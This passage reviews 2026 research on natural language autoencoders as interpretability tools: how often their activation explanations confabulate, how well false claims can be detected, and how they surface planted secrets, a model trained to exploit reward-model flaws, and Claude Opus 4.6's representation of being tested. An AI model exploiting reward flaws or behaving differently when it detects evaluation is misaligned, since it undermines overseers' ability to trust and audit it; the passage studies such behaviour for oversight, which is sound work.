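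Another run added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. Reconstruction training removed it within 100 steps because it was the same for every activation and took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training therefore removes content that doesn't help reconstruction, but false content can help and so may remain. The experiment used one small model and little training data.

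*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model checked each claim against the source text and classified 76% to 93% as unsupported or contradicted. When the team retrained NLAs on three models, an index that combines such claims with writing defects rose as the variance explained increased. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims on Claude models. Their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 also did better than the small ones. According to the Alignment Forum post, 64% of its claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details.

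The explanations still contain information about the source text. Lek and colleagues gave a language model an explanation without the source and asked it a question about the source, such as who lent a book to whom. They then repeated the question with the explanation of a nearly identical text that had the opposite answer. After a few hundred training steps, the model gave the correct answer a probability roughly 3 to 11 times as high with the right explanation as with the wrong one. The count of unsupported claims can also overstate error, because a judge who had only the source text could mark a claim as unsupported even if it correctly described a word that the model was about to write.

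Reconstruction can also miss differences that matter. For activations and reconstructions of length 1, Lek and colleagues show that the smallest possible average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The average is zero, so the error is 2. An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but right and left also average to zero, and the error stays at 2. Training gives no reward for this true and useful statement. The team's alternative, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor remove noise from a blurred copy of the activation, where knowing "horizontal" does help. It kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

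*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how well true explanations can be told from false ones. It used the natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) own reconstructor, with access to the real activation, as an idealised reader. The reconstructor ranked the explanation of the right activation above explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the original explanation above a version with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, which is compatible with guessing, given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points. Rewording the explanations changed little, so the NLA's two parts had probably not developed a private language. But the test treats the original explanation as true, and many originals already contain false claims, which may make one more hard to notice.

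### Planting, deleting and editing content

NLAs have done better than the older verbalisers when researchers planted information in a model. Several groups use "taboo" models, which are language models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies NLAs trained on four original models to twelve fine-tuned versions, whose secret words were moon, ship or snow. The secret word appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of text positions. The NLAs had not been trained on the fine-tuned models, so they could not have learned the secrets from them. But the conversations contain hints, and a verbaliser might guess "moon" from a text about a light in the night sky. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) verbalises the difference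 between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models, and recovers the word for most of the models. Subtraction should cancel much of what both models encode from the same text, which makes guessing from the hints less likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a larger planted secret, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model had then learned to exploit those flaws. An auditing program with an NLA could discover this without access to the training data, but one with an SAE did not do so reliably. However, the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained traces of the fictional study. An explanation that mentions the study may therefore come from the verbaliser's weights rather than the activation.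 This matters less for an audit, because the copy learned the secret from the same documents. Explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer did not mention reward models, which suggests that the activation contributed too.

The same team also deleted claims from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the effect varied too much for this test to be used to check individual claims. True claims were also more likely to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. The team therefore recommends reading NLA explanations for recurring themes.

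A more demanding test is to edit the explanation and check whether the target model's behaviour changes. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at that point mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The team replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with the new rhyme about half the time, though the edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely by putting it into the vector. The team also changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector.

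Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that such edits show a causal link between the activation and the behaviour, but argue that this does not make the explanation's wording true. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may react as it would to a prompt that mentions a penalty, whether or not the activation originally contained a "belief" about rewards.

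The nearest equivalent to removing a lesion is an experiment on whether Claude Opus 4.6 represents that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shifted the model's activations towards or away from this idea and counted how many transcripts had an NLA explanation that mentioned a test. On all six evaluations, the count rose when they shifted towards the idea and fell when they shifted away. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic lowered the count or left it unchanged. As a control, they ran the NLA on 50 ordinary coding transcripts and found such mentions in two, both about designing evaluations.

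This is better evidence than a reconstruction score because the report followed a change the researchers had made. But Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation encoding only a prompt's artificial style would change in the same way, so the tests support "the model distinguishes these situations" more than "the model believes it is being tested".

### Where the comparison with imaging breaks

Researchers record the whole activation, whereas a fast MRI scan samples only part of k-space. They lose information later, when an SAE keeps 32 features or an NLA condenses the activation into a few hundred words. They can therefore calculate the remainder, x − x̂, for every input, which a radiologist cannot do for a patient. But the remainder is a list of numbers that nobody can read. If an NLA explains 70% of the variance, the other 30% is in that remainder.

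Researchers sometimes deliberately leave out data because generating explanations takes a lot of compute. An NLA reads one layer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript in their tests of evaluation awareness. In one evaluation, the model openly stated its suspicion of a test more often than the NLA detected it, apparently because the sample usually missed the relevant sentences.

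The second difference is that imaging researchers can compare a reconstruction with a complete scan, however imperfect, whereas an activation provides a reference only for the reconstructed numbers, not for the words. Denamganaï distinguishes truths about the input text, truths about the activation, and truths about the whole computation, such as what the model intends. Only claims about the input can be checked against a transcript, and these are the least useful for overseeing a model because anyone can read the transcript. Planted facts serve as phantoms and have the same weakness, since a method may handle an artificial secret better or worse than a natural one.

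A lesion also matters whether or not a reconstruction shows it, because a 9 mm metastasis can change the treatment a patient needs. A feature is a direction that one SAE found, and the "trainers" feature shows that such a direction can be real, easy to label and of no interest. Researchers therefore cannot count missed features as the Oslo team counted missed metastases unless they first agree on what the network must represent.

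Interpretability researchers can change the object they study and run it again, an advantage that medicine lacks. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A map of the model's features suggested that "Texas" was an intermediate step. When the team suppressed that feature and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The experiment could have refuted the explanation if it had been wrong. But the features came from a substitute model trained to imitate Claude, and analyzing each prompt took considerable human effort. Šekrst and Geld say this effort is why researchers look for methods, such as NLAs, that produce explanations without it.
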